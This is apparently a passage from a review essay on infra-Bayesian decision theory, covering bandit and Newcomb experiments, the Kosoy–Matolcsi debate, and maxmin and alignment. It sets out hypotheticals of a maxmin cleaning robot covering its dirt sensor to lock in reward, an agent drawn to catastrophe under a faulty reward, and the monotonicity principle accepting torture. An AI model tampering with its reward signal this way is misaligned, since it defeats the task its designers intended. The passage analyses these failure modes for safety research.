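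In a second experiment, the chance of reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. Both chances may change at every step, perhaps as an adversary chooses. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Compared with pulling the better arm, it loses at most 0.3 a step in expectation, when arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4. A Bayesian whose prior puts all its weight on arm 1 being better can lose 0.5 a step. Aryal and colleagues used such extreme priors to show how much the choice of prior matters, and acknowledge that a uniform prior would also favour arm 2.

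They also list linear regret among their agent's limitations. In this experiment, the regret is linear because the benchmark is someone who knows the actual chances at every step. Measured against the maxmin value of 0.4, the agent has no regret, even if arm 1 gives better rewards for years and the agent never switches.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. But it was given the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn and no imprecision to handle. Any agent that compared whole policies using the same description would have made the same choice. The experiment confirms that the program can represent such problems, which standard reinforcement learners often handle badly.

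Non-realizability motivates the work, but none of these experiments tests an agent whose informative hypotheses are all false. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior gave the risky world a weight of 1%, so it had a grain of truth and could recognise its mistake after the first catastrophe. The traps aren't irreversible, since the agent keeps playing after a loss of 1,000. Aryal and colleagues are working on multi-step decisions, while large hypothesis classes and continuous states remain open problems.

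### Is the ideal agent a useful model?

Matolcsi also criticised the research programme as a whole, partly because by 2023 it had produced many definitions and conjectures but very few proved advantages over AIXI. The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 largely answer this criticism, because they give explicit learning rates for large classes of imprecise hypotheses. They don't resolve the stove example, since the policy that touches the stove in alternating weather already has almost no regret. They also make no progress on traps or computing time.

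Another criticism was that an agent that can cope with many kinds of world needs a very broad prior, which makes learning slow and may make the prior impossible to compute. Kosoy expects that a prior can be both rich and practical. A version of Solomonoff's prior limited to fast programs would nearly work, and fails only because some problems with easily checked answers are apparently hard to solve. The success of deep learning in many fields also suggests that simple algorithms can learn a great deal. However, nobody has yet constructed a rich and practical prior for imprecise hypotheses.

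Matolcsi's deepest doubt was whether real AI systems will resemble any ideal agent closely enough for the theory to be useful. The case for studying ideal agents relies on examples like chess. A strong chess program approximates minimax, the rule of choosing the move with the best outcome against perfect play. If someone proves that minimax never falls for a certain opening trap, they can predict that the program won't either, without examining its neural network. Matolcsi's counterexample is Napoleon, who had goals and changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but British generals would have gained nothing from knowing whether he was closer to a Bayesian or an infra-Bayesian. Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AI systems to be jumbles of heuristics like him.

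Kosoy hopes either that developers will build powerful systems on principles they understand, or that a better theory of deep learning will show how trained networks approximate an ideal agent. Neither has happened. For now, the regret theorems apply to agents designed to satisfy them, and support few conclusions about a network trained in some other way.

### Guaranteed reward and alignment

Aryal and colleagues consider maxmin relevant to safety because it gives a lower bound on performance instead of a prediction of the average. But the bound applies to whatever reward function the designer wrote. In the trap bandit, the agent is careful only because the catastrophe has a reward of −1,000. If the designer forgets this and the catastrophe has a reward of 0, the trapped arm is worth about 0.7 and the other 0.3. The agent then learns to pull the trapped arm and has almost no regret under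 that reward function, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe over 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Worst-case planning can make a faulty reward more harmful. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward comes from a dirt sensor. If the robot cleans, its expected reward is somewhere between 0.7 and 1, depending on how people use the room. If it covers the sensor, it gets 0.8 for certain. A Bayesian agent that expects 0.85 from cleaning will clean, but a maxmin agent will cover the sensor, because tampering removes the uncertainty about its reward.

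Imprecision could instead represent uncertainty about what people want. An agent that knew only that the loss from the catastrophe was between 0 and 1,000 would avoid the trapped arm. This brings back the trade-off between true and informative hypotheses. If the set of possible losses leaves out the real one, the guarantee fails, and if the agent considers every possible reward function, every action has an equally bad worst case. The learning algorithms also need to observe the reward, or an outcome that determines it. People's preferences can't be observed this way, so a designer would also need a theory of how people's behaviour provides evidence about what they want.

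Kosoy addresses goals separately in an extension called infra-Bayesian physicalism, where an agent's values depend on which computations are running anywhere in the universe, and a second copy of the same computation adds nothing. A disturbing consequence, known as the monotonicity principle, is that the agent acts as if nothing had negative value, and would accept someone's torture in exchange for a child's ice cream. This happens when the agent's hypotheses place no constraints on unobserved places. In the worst case, every possible kind of suffering then already exists somewhere, so causing more doesn't make that case worse, but creating a new pleasure improves it.

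Matolcsi regards this as close to fatal, and argues that other infra-Bayesian agents would have a similar problem if additional copies of an experience matter less and less to them. Kosoy replied that the conclusion also requires hypotheses under which anything might be running somewhere. Physicalism uses such hypotheses because they have convenient mathematical properties, which may not be necessary. Kosoy also suggested that an agent with limited resources would rarely create suffering, because it could use them to create something good instead. That is weak protection, since creating suffering might be a way to gain some later benefit with few resources.

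They also disagree about what kind of AI to aim for. Matolcsi distrusts any system that maximises a fixed measure of value across the universe, and would prefer one with limited, short-term goals that reports surprising discoveries and lets people decide what to do about them. Kosoy doesn't propose building a maximiser on present assumptions, and sees the mathematics as a way to find out which assumptions are safe.
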